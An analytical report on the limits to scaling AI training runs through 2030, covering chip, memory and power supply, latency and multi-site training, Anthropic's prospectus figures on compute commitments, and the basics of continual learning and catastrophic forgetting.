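Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. In 2024, TSMC could easily make enough processors, since 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips took only about 5% of its capacity for that class of chip. The constraint was advanced packaging, which joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. This step needs special equipment and trained staff. One wafer, a disc of silicon, holds enough processors for 28 H100s. TSMC was raising its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month at the end of 2024, and planned to increase it by 60% a year after that.

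High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was nearly sold out until 2026, even though its makers expected to double or triple output during 2024. Much of that increase came from converting factory lines that had made ordinary DRAM, the memory used in most computers. Makers can keep converting lines only as long as other memory buyers go short. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main HBM supplier, expected HBM demand to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected output to grow 45%.

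From these figures the study projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year. After dividing the chips among companies and setting some aside to serve users, it estimated that the largest run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for 9e29 FLOP. The estimate ranges from 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. The target of 2e29 FLOP would need about 16 million H100 equivalents for six months.

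This part of the forecast has held up so far. The study also assumed that each year's new chips would be 44% faster than the previous year's, so total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI's later *AI in 2030* uses a factor of 2.3. The memory estimate is less certain because it relies on supplier statements from 2024. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory delays finished chips no matter how many processors TSMC can make.

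### The latency wall

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because some steps have to happen one after another and each takes a minimum time. Epoch AI's name for the resulting limit is the latency wall. A run lasts at least

T = t × L × D/B

Here t is the shortest time in which one layer can process a batch, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and B is the number of tokens in a batch. D/B is therefore the number of batches. The model must process them one after another because each batch starts from the parameters as updated after the previous one.

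Each layer does four matrix multiplications in a row, and the batch goes through every layer twice, once forwards and once backwards, which makes eight multiplications per layer. Starting each one takes about 4.5 microseconds on the chip, and the chips that share the work then need 9.2 microseconds to exchange results, for a total of 13.7 microseconds. t is therefore about 110 microseconds (8 × 13.7).

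L and D both depend on the number of parameters, N. At the compute-optimal ratio, D is 20N. The models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained fit L = 0.088 × N^0.27, so bigger models have more layers, though not in proportion. For B, the study takes 60 million tokens, a figure rumoured for GPT-4. Larger batches would mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size the extra tokens hardly improve each adjustment. Putting all this into the first formula gives

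N^1.27 = T × B / (20 × 0.088 × t)

If the training time T is nine months, or 2.3e7 seconds, N is about 700 trillion parameters. Training compute is 6ND, which equals 120N² when D = 20N, or about 6e31 FLOP. As a check, a model this size would have about 900 layers and take a tenth of a second per batch, so its 233 million batches would take nine months.

That figure is too generous, because it assumes chips exchange results only within a server of eight. A cluster of 300 million H100s would also have to pass results between servers, which raises the time per multiplication to about 50 microseconds and the time per layer to 400 microseconds. This lowers the largest possible run to 7e30 FLOP. If useful batch sizes grow with the model, as some researchers suspect, the limit rises about tenfold. The study's final estimate is 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP.

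Under the second formula, cutting the run from nine months to three lowers the limit by a factor of 5.6, from 7e30 to about 1.2e30, which is still six times the 2e29 target. The derivation applies to pretraining and leaves out the waiting times specific to RL, where a model writes each attempt one token at a time and an attempt can be very long.

### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get 6 GW in one place can divide each training batch among several campuses. Each campus computes corrections to the parameters from its share, and the campuses combine these corrections before starting the next batch. This adds two delays, the time a signal takes to travel between campuses and the time it takes to send so much data.

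Signal travel time between data centres does little to limit the size of a training run. The study's hypothetical 11,000-kilometre fibre loop would join the main American data centre regions. Light travels through fibre at 200,000 kilometres a second, so one trip around the loop takes 55 milliseconds. Combining the corrections takes two trips, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a training run of 6e31 FLOP.

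Data volume is the bigger constraint. A model with 16 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 128 terabits, and each site sends about twice that, or 256 terabits, per update. One of the best network switches of 2024 carried 51.2 terabits a second, so each update takes 5 seconds. That allows only about 5 million updates in 300 days, which limits the largest run to 3e28 FLOP, well short of the target.

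The study projected that developers would put 8 to 32 switches on each connection and that switches would become several times faster by 2030. It estimated a bandwidth of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits a second, enough for training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. The connections would cost little compared with the cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits a second cost $165 million, so 20 of them, enough for the low end of the estimate, would cost $3.3 billion, though fibre on land has different costs.

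These ceilings assume that communication takes up the entire 300 days. Unless the chips can keep computing while the data moves, the run has to be longer or smaller. Google has shown that the approach works by training Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre, although it didn't say how far apart they were. *AI in 2030* predicts more training across multiple sites because RL and synthetic data both require models to generate a lot of text, and separate sites can generate it with much less communication than pretraining needs.

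### Later projections

The 2024 study asked what suppliers could deliver. Three publications from 2025 mostly extended past growth to see what developers would want.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on 500 machines built since 2019. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5x a year, with equal contributions from more chips and faster chips. Their cost grew 1.9x a year and their power needs 2.0x. In March 2025, the largest was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, used about $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 megawatts. If these trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. It would perform 2e22 operations a second, or about 1e29 FLOP over 150 days at 40% utilisation. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing, but it is less likely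 to miss the largest machines because they are the hardest to hide.

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, projected the power needed for single training runs by dividing the growth in training compute, 4x to 5x a year, by the growth in chip efficiency and in the length of runs. They estimate that power will grow by up to 2.9x a year, compared with a historical rate of 2.2x, and that the largest run in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. Over five years, growth of 2.2x a year multiplies power by 52, and growth of 2.9x multiplies it by 205. They didn't model whether anyone could supply that much electricity, and they describe the upper end as especially uncertain.

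*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the power needed for a frontier training run will reach about 10 GW if it keeps growing 2.1x a year. A run of that size would use about 1e29 FLOP.

| Projection | Method | Power in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | What utilities and chipmakers could supply | 1–5 GW at one site, 2–45 GW over several | 2e29 FLOP |
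| Pilz and colleagues | Trend in the largest machines | 9 GW | About 1e29 FLOP (calculated above) |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | Trend in training compute and power | 4–16 GW | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Trend in training compute and power | About 10 GW | 1e29 FLOP |

*AI in 2030* projects a training run that uses more power but less compute than the one in the 2024 study, so it needs over three times as much power per FLOP. Much of the difference comes from the assumed length of the run. The 2024 study's estimate of 6 GW assumed that runs would grow to 216 days, and at Llama's 72 days the same run would need 18 GW. *AI in 2030* suggests that run lengths may already be levelling off. Epoch AI and EPRI expect them to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. They add that a limit on run length might slow the growth of compute instead of making developers build bigger clusters, in which case their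 lower figures are the better guide.

### What had been built by November 2026

The largest single site passed 1 GW in 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1,037 MW, SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add about 20% at companies such as Amazon, which brings New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW. New Carlisle therefore reached the low end of the 2024 study's estimate for a single campus in 2030 more than three years early.

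Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, sometimes by counting the cooling units on a roof. It says about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's hardware could plausibly draw between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. The biggest site does not necessarily host the biggest run, because a company can divide a site between many jobs, and Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre whether or not a network joins them. New Carlisle has the most power, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as having the most computing capacity.

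Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, which is faster than the 2.5x a year that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Two years is a short period for estimating a trend, and construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of hardware in the second quarter of 2028. Growing from New Carlisle's present size to that level would mean a doubling time of about 16 months.

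That slower pace would still nearly match the projections. To reach 9 GW by June 2030, the record has to double about every 15 months. The apparent slowdown may also be partly an artefact, because Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started. The fastest builders go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years, so construction may not yet have started on some of the largest sites of 2028. With overheads, Fairwater would draw about 2.7 GW. By the 2024 study's conversion, which assumes 2030 chips and a 216-day run, that is enough for about 9e28 FLOP.

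The 2024 study's central projection of total power looks too low. It implied about 8 GW for US AI data centres in mid-2026. Epoch AI's July 2026 figure for the whole world was in the tens of gigawatts, and its work with EPRI assumes that the US has about half of the world total.

### Are half of US sites late?

In spring 2026, several outlets reported that about half of planned US data centres were running late or had been abandoned. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, stated this as a fact about planned projects in general, while Futurism's *Cancel Culture* presented it as a forecast for sites due to open that year. Both relayed a Bloomberg article of 1 April, which relied on the research firm Sightline Climate.

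Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30% to 50% of the data centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. It was tracking 777 large projects announced since 2024. About 140 of them, totalling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and a large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) accurately reported in February that up to half "could face delays", but later reports left out that this was a prediction and that it was global.

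"Cancelled" was the weakest part. A co-author of the Sightline report told Latitude Media that the firm had counted nine cancellations in all.

In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute Sightline's prediction. They argue that Sightline took press releases at face value, including some from developers with no customer, financing or equipment on order. The three work for SemiAnalysis, which checks permits and satellite images for each site. They say the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Their forecast of how much capacity the big cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months.

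SemiAnalysis sells a tracker that competes with Sightline's, and its tone reflects that, but its argument is good. A project's failure to open in 2026 is weak evidence about the supply of computing if it was never going to open that year. Sightline's finding that 26% of the capacity due in 2025 came late is more useful. Both firms find that newer and less experienced developers have the most trouble. One such developer promised the cloud company Nebius 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 running by then. Frontier training depends mostly on a few very large sites with rich owners, so the average delay across all projects probably overstates the risk to the next large training run.

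### Transformers, queues and permits

Even well-funded data centre owners have to wait for equipment. Large transformers, which convert electricity between the grid's voltage and the site's, took 24 to 30 months to arrive before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to Sightline figures reported by The Standard. The 2024 study allowed for a wait of up to two years. Gas turbines, the usual way to generate power without the grid, also take several years to arrive. Sightline found that only 3% of the data centres due in 2026 planned to rely entirely on their own power, and a quarter hadn't disclosed any power source.

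Queues to connect to the grid are long but hard to interpret. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator ERCOT was assessing requests for more than 410 GW of new demand, over 87% of it from data centres. The state's all-time peak demand is about 85 GW. Developers often apply in several places and build wherever they are approved first, and SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of the Texas requests to be phantom projects. A new state law requires proof of control over the land and a study fee of at least $100,000, and speculative filings have started to slow. The length of the queue is therefore a poor guide to how much power Texas can supply, but serious projects still have to wait while ERCOT sorts through the others.

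Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. The research firm Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first three months of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same months. Knuhtsen and colleagues found bills in at least 12 states to temporarily ban new data centres, but the bans that passed mostly covered places where nobody was building. In April, Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, and Maine had less than 5 megawatts of data centre capacity planned.

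Permits can hold up major projects, such as the Stargate campus in New Mexico. Its developers planned to power it with two gas plants, each emitting just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026, Oracle, which is developing the site, replaced the planned turbines with cleaner fuel cells. These also need gas, but the state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline.

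SemiAnalysis moved its estimate of first power at the site to 2029. In November, Epoch AI still listed the site for completion in 2028, at 1,750 megawatts, which would make it the third-largest AI data centre in the world. These are two of the most careful trackers, and their dates differ by at least a year.

### What developers can build and what they will pay for

The 2024 study covered only what is possible. It estimated that the hardware for a training run of 2e29 FLOP would cost about $200 billion if the run lasted three months, or $100 billion if it lasted six. Building gas plants and buying the fuel would add about 20% to the cost of the chips in 2024 and 40% by 2030, because chips get cheaper faster than they get more efficient. A developer could afford this, but getting the power quickly is harder. A new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants had been waiting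 about five years for a grid connection. The study suggested that power would be the first constraint, but that companies could expand it more easily than chip production if they planned three to five years ahead.

Pilz and colleagues likewise expect power to be the main constraint. They think the chips and the $200 billion are within reach, given commitments like the $500 billion announced for Stargate.

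*AI in 2030*, by contrast, treats power, chips and data as problems that developers can solve through 2030 and calls investment the key uncertainty. It argues that spending plans already support the trend to 2028, after which investors need to see returns. The $200 billion would pay for a cluster used to train and serve many models, so each model's share of the cost would be in the billions.

Money was tighter by mid-2026 but had not run out. Epoch AI calculated that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle together were on course to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter than their businesses brought in as cash. They would then have to borrow or use savings, which companies of their size can do for some time. Epoch AI's August study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Until about 2028, the schedule for larger training runs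 therefore depends more on construction and permits than on willingness to pay.

*AI in 2030*'s figures imply another limit on training runs. In 2025, the largest run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it lasted. Training compute was growing 4x to 5x a year and total AI computing power only 2.3x, so at 4.5x the largest run's share roughly doubles each year. The 2024 study estimated that one company could put at most about a quarter of the total into a single run. At these rates, the largest run would reach that share in 2029, or in 2030 if runs get 15% longer each year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, unless its developer diverted chips from paying users or bought them from rivals.

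## What company records show about compute and how it is divided

The world's supply of chips limits the largest possible training run, but a developer can use only the chips it has bought or rented, and it needs most of those for other work. Companies rarely publish how many chips they have or how they divide them. The main exception is Anthropic, which filed an S-1, the prospectus for a public share sale, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Investors can sue a company that misstates its finances in an S-1, so these figures are more trustworthy than those from a leak or an interview. Anthropic amended the filing twice in November and listed on the Nasdaq on the 19th.

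### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That was three times as much as in 2024 and more than half of its operating expenses. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. The third quarter cost nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

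Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on compute rented under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the first amendment, in which Anthropic says that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic gives the cost of this capacity and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the two main reasons why an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70.

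Part of the growth in spending therefore came from higher prices, and Anthropic's computing power probably grew more slowly than its bill in that quarter. The much larger net loss in the headlines, $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, is almost useless for estimating compute because about $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by the rise in Anthropic's own valuation (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

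### Six totals for long-term commitments

Between September and November 2026, news outlets gave totals from $417 billion to $900.9 billion for what Anthropic had promised to spend on compute. They were counting different contracts in different versions of the prospectus.

| Total | Version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Apparently the October filing | Signed agreements with compute suppliers |
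| About $450 billion | October draft | Cloud agreements |
| $518 billion | September draft | Deals with six partners, including chip leases |
| $782–807 billion | Filing of 26 October | Outside sum of every named deal, whether or not the amount is fixed |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

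The $518 billion is the easiest to reconstruct, from the amounts that Reuters reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*:

- Broadcom, $161.2 billion in leases of Google-designed chips
- Google, $111.1 billion
- Amazon, $110 billion
- SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $84.5 billion
- Microsoft, $31.4 billion
- AMD, about $20 billion

Reuters reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of the $518 billion total whether or not it uses the capacity. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to that share. Reuters gave the spending period as a decade, but the version of its story in The Korea Times said Anthropic would spend the full amount in the coming year. That must be a mistake, because the November filings list about $70 billion due over the next 12 months.

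The $450 billion figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article quoted by the blogger Zvi. It covers cloud agreements, so it appears to leave out the Broadcom leases. The contracts the Journal names add up to about $338 billion, including up to $86 billion for two smaller providers, Nscale and Lambda. The SpaceXAI deal, which had grown to as much as $120.5 billion by October, would roughly account for the rest.

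The $417 billion is harder to date. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune article, says that Anthropic had signed these agreements by the end of 2025. That date is probably wrong, because the big Google and Amazon commitments only began in April and May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* also puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at the end of 2025 at only about $55 billion, excluding leases. Fortune's higher total of $542 billion to $567 billion adds capacity that Anthropic has reserved for 2028 to 2031.

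Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in the October filing, so Tom's Hardware added up the named deals and got $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Such sums mix minimum payments with upper limits and estimates. A week later, Anthropic published its own total of $900.9 billion. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists a further $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed amounts. Excluding those deals reduces the Tom's Hardware sum to about $637 billion, so more than a quarter of Anthropic's total seems to come from contracts that the October filing did not itemise.

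### What a commitment leaves open

Even the best of these totals covers more than the next Claude model needs, because the contracts also have to serve Anthropic's customers, its research and several generations of models, some of them not yet designed. Anthropic expects to incur about half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, and much of the rest extends to 2045. At the prices used earlier, the $70.7 billion it owes in the year to September 2027 would pay for 70 to 135 training runs of 5e26 FLOP, which is obviously far more than it plans.

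Anthropic may never receive some of the capacity, or may not keep it. Either side can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time. Anthropic warns in the amended filing that partners may fail to raise the money for the chips. OpenAI has already paused a large project of its own, the Stargate data centre in the UK, citing regulation and energy costs.

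Contracts can also grow quickly. SpaceX's prospectus listed payments of $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic through May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. By October, the two companies had agreed on about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Anthropic can at least afford the first year. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is nearly twice the payments due by September 2027. It then raised more by going public. A private share sale to companies including Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD brought in another $26 billion, so some of the money for chips is coming from the companies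 that sell them.

### How much capacity each developer has

Power and chip counts are better measures of capacity than dollars, since they don't change with rental prices. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its power capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its year-end capacity was about 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025.

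Epoch AI converts this into H100 equivalents. By that measure, OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, a 17-fold increase in two years. Power grew only about 9.5-fold, so the remaining factor of 1.8 must have come from newer chips.

For the other companies, Epoch AI estimates compute from financial filings, analysts' estimates, its own study of large data centres and whatever the companies have disclosed about power. It counts the compute a developer uses, whoever owns it, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. The compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab is hard to estimate because their parent companies own huge numbers of chips and don't publish how many the labs get.

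| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

In April 2026, OpenAI told investors in a memo that building early and aggressively had given it a critical edge over Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a more powerful model that it was offering only to selected partners, and some observers doubted that it had enough chips to serve such a large model widely. OpenAI wanted money from the memo's readers, so its claim alone is weak evidence. Epoch AI's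 figures support the claim for the end of 2025, when OpenAI had nearly 50% more computing power than Anthropic. Anthropic's share of the table would correspond to about 1.3 GW if its chips were as efficient as OpenAI's.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic has probably shrunk since then. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending has grown about 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic was paying a premium for much of that compute, so OpenAI's lead may be larger in chips than in spending.

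### Customers, research and final runs

Anthropic's accounts separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research and training. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers accounted for at most $2.38 billion, or 27%, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. Free access to Claude accounted for up to another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

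A year earlier, serving had taken up to 44% and research at least about half. So research's share rose in a year when revenue grew 14-fold. The figures for free access and research are partly estimates because Anthropic doesn't report the split directly.

Anthropic's own use of Claude makes the research figure harder to interpret. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Some of the "research" compute therefore runs finished models that write code, and the filing does not report that share separately.

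Using figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on serving in 2025. The total of $6.8 billion is within 10% of the $7.33 billion that Anthropic later reported in its filing. This is some reason to trust similar estimates for companies that haven't filed a prospectus.

Denain and Wu cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving models and research and development, with a larger share for serving than in 2024. The 2025 estimate doesn't separate final training runs from other research.

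The comparison with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, is only weak evidence that a company that follows others should need fewer experiments because it can see what already works. Final runs took about 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, against about 10% at OpenAI. But much of MiniMax's total comes from one family of video models, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate to within a factor of ten. Without that family, MiniMax's share also falls to about 12%.

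These shares also measure spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between trials. Final runs therefore make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

### Training compute of particular models

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, which implies roughly 1e26 to 6e26 FLOP over its estimated number of training days at 40% utilisation. That many H100s would be 10% to 26% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, but 2% to 6% a year later.

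GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI relied more on RL. Based on the capacity figures, OpenAI probably had enough chips for another run the size of GPT-4.5. It more likely lacked the compute for experiments at that scale, which fits the 2024 estimate that it spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs.

Much less information is public about the frontier models of 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, the only figure is Brockman's count of more than 100,000 chips, and total compute also depends on how long the chips ran and at what utilisation. If the run lasted between 60 and 180 days at 15% to 40% utilisation, the total could vary eightfold.

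The filing allows a rough estimate of the compute Anthropic used for final runs. If those runs took between a tenth and a quarter of the $5.93 billion, as at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, all of Anthropic's final runs in those six months cost $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion in total. At the earlier prices, that would buy between 3e26 and 1.4e27 FLOP. The estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because Anthropic may well divide its compute differently and its chips may be cheaper per FLOP.

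The Decoder reports speculation that Mythos was the first model with 10 trillion parameters. The evidence is poor, since part of it is Musk's statement that his own company was training a model of that size. Training a model that used all 10 trillion parameters for every token, with 20 training tokens per parameter, would take 1.2e28 FLOP. At the same prices, this would cost $12 billion to $25 billion, well above Anthropic's total compute bill for 2025. Newer chips would lower the cost, but probably not by enough to make such a training run plausible. If Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, it almost certainly uses only a small part of them for each token.

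### Competition between serving and training

Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work and says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it put two thirds of its compute into research, training and internal use. It evidently chose to leave some demand from paying customers unmet so it could keep developing models. Heavy customer demand therefore doesn't automatically reduce the compute available for the next model, at least at a company that can raise money as easily as Anthropic.

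In March 2025, a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million new users in one hour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had borrowed compute from its research division and slowed the release of new features, according to UncoverAlpha's *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*. The investor newsletter also counts five major outages at Anthropic in March 2026 and attributes them to a shortage of compute, though outages can have other causes.

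By mid-2026, the compute shortage seemed to be getting worse across the industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model in which the number of tokens the world's chips can generate grows 3x to 4x a year, while demand grows about 10x. The comparison is rough, and Epoch AI presents it as the opinion of two of its researchers. If it is approximately right, the gap between demand and supply more than doubles each year until prices rise or customers give up. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) likewise concluded in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies were due to spend nearly $700 billion that year.

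Better efficiency offsets some of the demand for compute. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, partly because its price is lower and partly because it runs more efficiently. But cheaper models attract more use, and Axios reports that use has been growing faster than costs have fallen, so total spending keeps rising.

Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in the third quarter of 2026 it was relying on orders from 2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of the present level. It bought more capacity on short-term contracts at a higher price, and took an operating loss, rather than cut research or turn away more customers. More of the capacity it ordered in advance is now due. Minimum payments under the Microsoft deal began in November 2026, the SpaceXAI deal should reach full size in December,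 and more Broadcom and AMD chips will follow in 2027. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides what share of its chips goes to training.

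## Experiments on learning after training

Developers may not know how to train models for continual learning, which means lasting improvement from new experience without loss of earlier abilities. If they don't, more chips and money can't provide it. A new employee usually remembers on Tuesday what a colleague explained on Monday, but a language model has to be given the explanation again.

### Why use does not change a model

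A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which developers freeze before release, so answering a question doesn't change them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change the weights either. Products that seem to remember a user keep text in a separate database and add it to the model's input when it is relevant.

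A model can still learn within one conversation. If the input contains three examples of a house style, the next answer will probably follow that style, because the network compares each new token with the earlier ones. This in-context learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the input. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this limitation to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

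Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights. If every conversation changed them, hostile users could teach the model to be racist, and ordinary users could gradually erase its training. AI researcher Andrew Lampinen writes in his essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that updating the weights often, or differently for each user, is also expensive and technically difficult.

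### How new training damages old abilities

Each training step reduces the error on the current batch of examples only. Examples from an earlier task don't enter the calculation, so nothing protects the weights that served them. A model with two weights is enough to show the effect:

output = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2

Suppose this model has learned an old task and then trains only on a new one:

- For the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. With both weights at 1, the model gets it right.
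- For the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model's output is 1, which is too low.
- Training raises w1 from 1 to 3. It leaves w2 alone, because x2 is 0 and w2 therefore made no difference to the error.
- The model now gets the new task right, but its output on the old task has risen from 2 to 4.

The model could have solved both tasks with the weights 3 and −1. Training on the new task alone can't find that solution because it doesn't change w2. Alternating between the two tasks finds it, which is why developers often mix old data into new training, a technique called replay. In a large network, the same damage happens across a huge number of weights, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. They have known about it since 1989, according to the history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

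How much a model forgets depends on how much the tasks overlap. If the old task had used only x2, raising w1 would have done no harm. Lampinen argues that large models forget less because adjustments for different tasks interfere less in wider networks. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch. He cites findings that the old knowledge often survives in the earlier layers and that most of the damage is near the output, so retraining the last layers can restore the old ability fairly easily.

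Transformer, by contrast, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. Neither piece gives figures, but ordinary practice supports Lampinen. Developers put one model through pretraining, fine-tuning and RL in turn, which would fail if each stage erased what the model learned in the previous one. For instance, further training made Gemini 3.1 Pro much better at abstract puzzles without lowering its score on long documents. Transformer therefore overstates the problem when it claims that updating a model requires retraining it on everything it already learned.

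A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. For example, some of its units may stop responding to any input, and then training no longer adjusts them. Common techniques such as weight decay greatly reduce the problem. Some researchers think it comes partly from experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, which real environments rarely do.

Even a system with perfect memory and full plasticity could have poor sample efficiency, needing thousands of examples where a person needs a few. Much of the argument about on-the-job learning concerns this problem, which is the least measured of the three.

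### Ways to carry experience forward

*Continual Learning Exam* describes every method with one formula. Without its time indices, it is:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them, such as notes and files, and e for the new experience. U is the method that turns experience into changes to θ, s or both.

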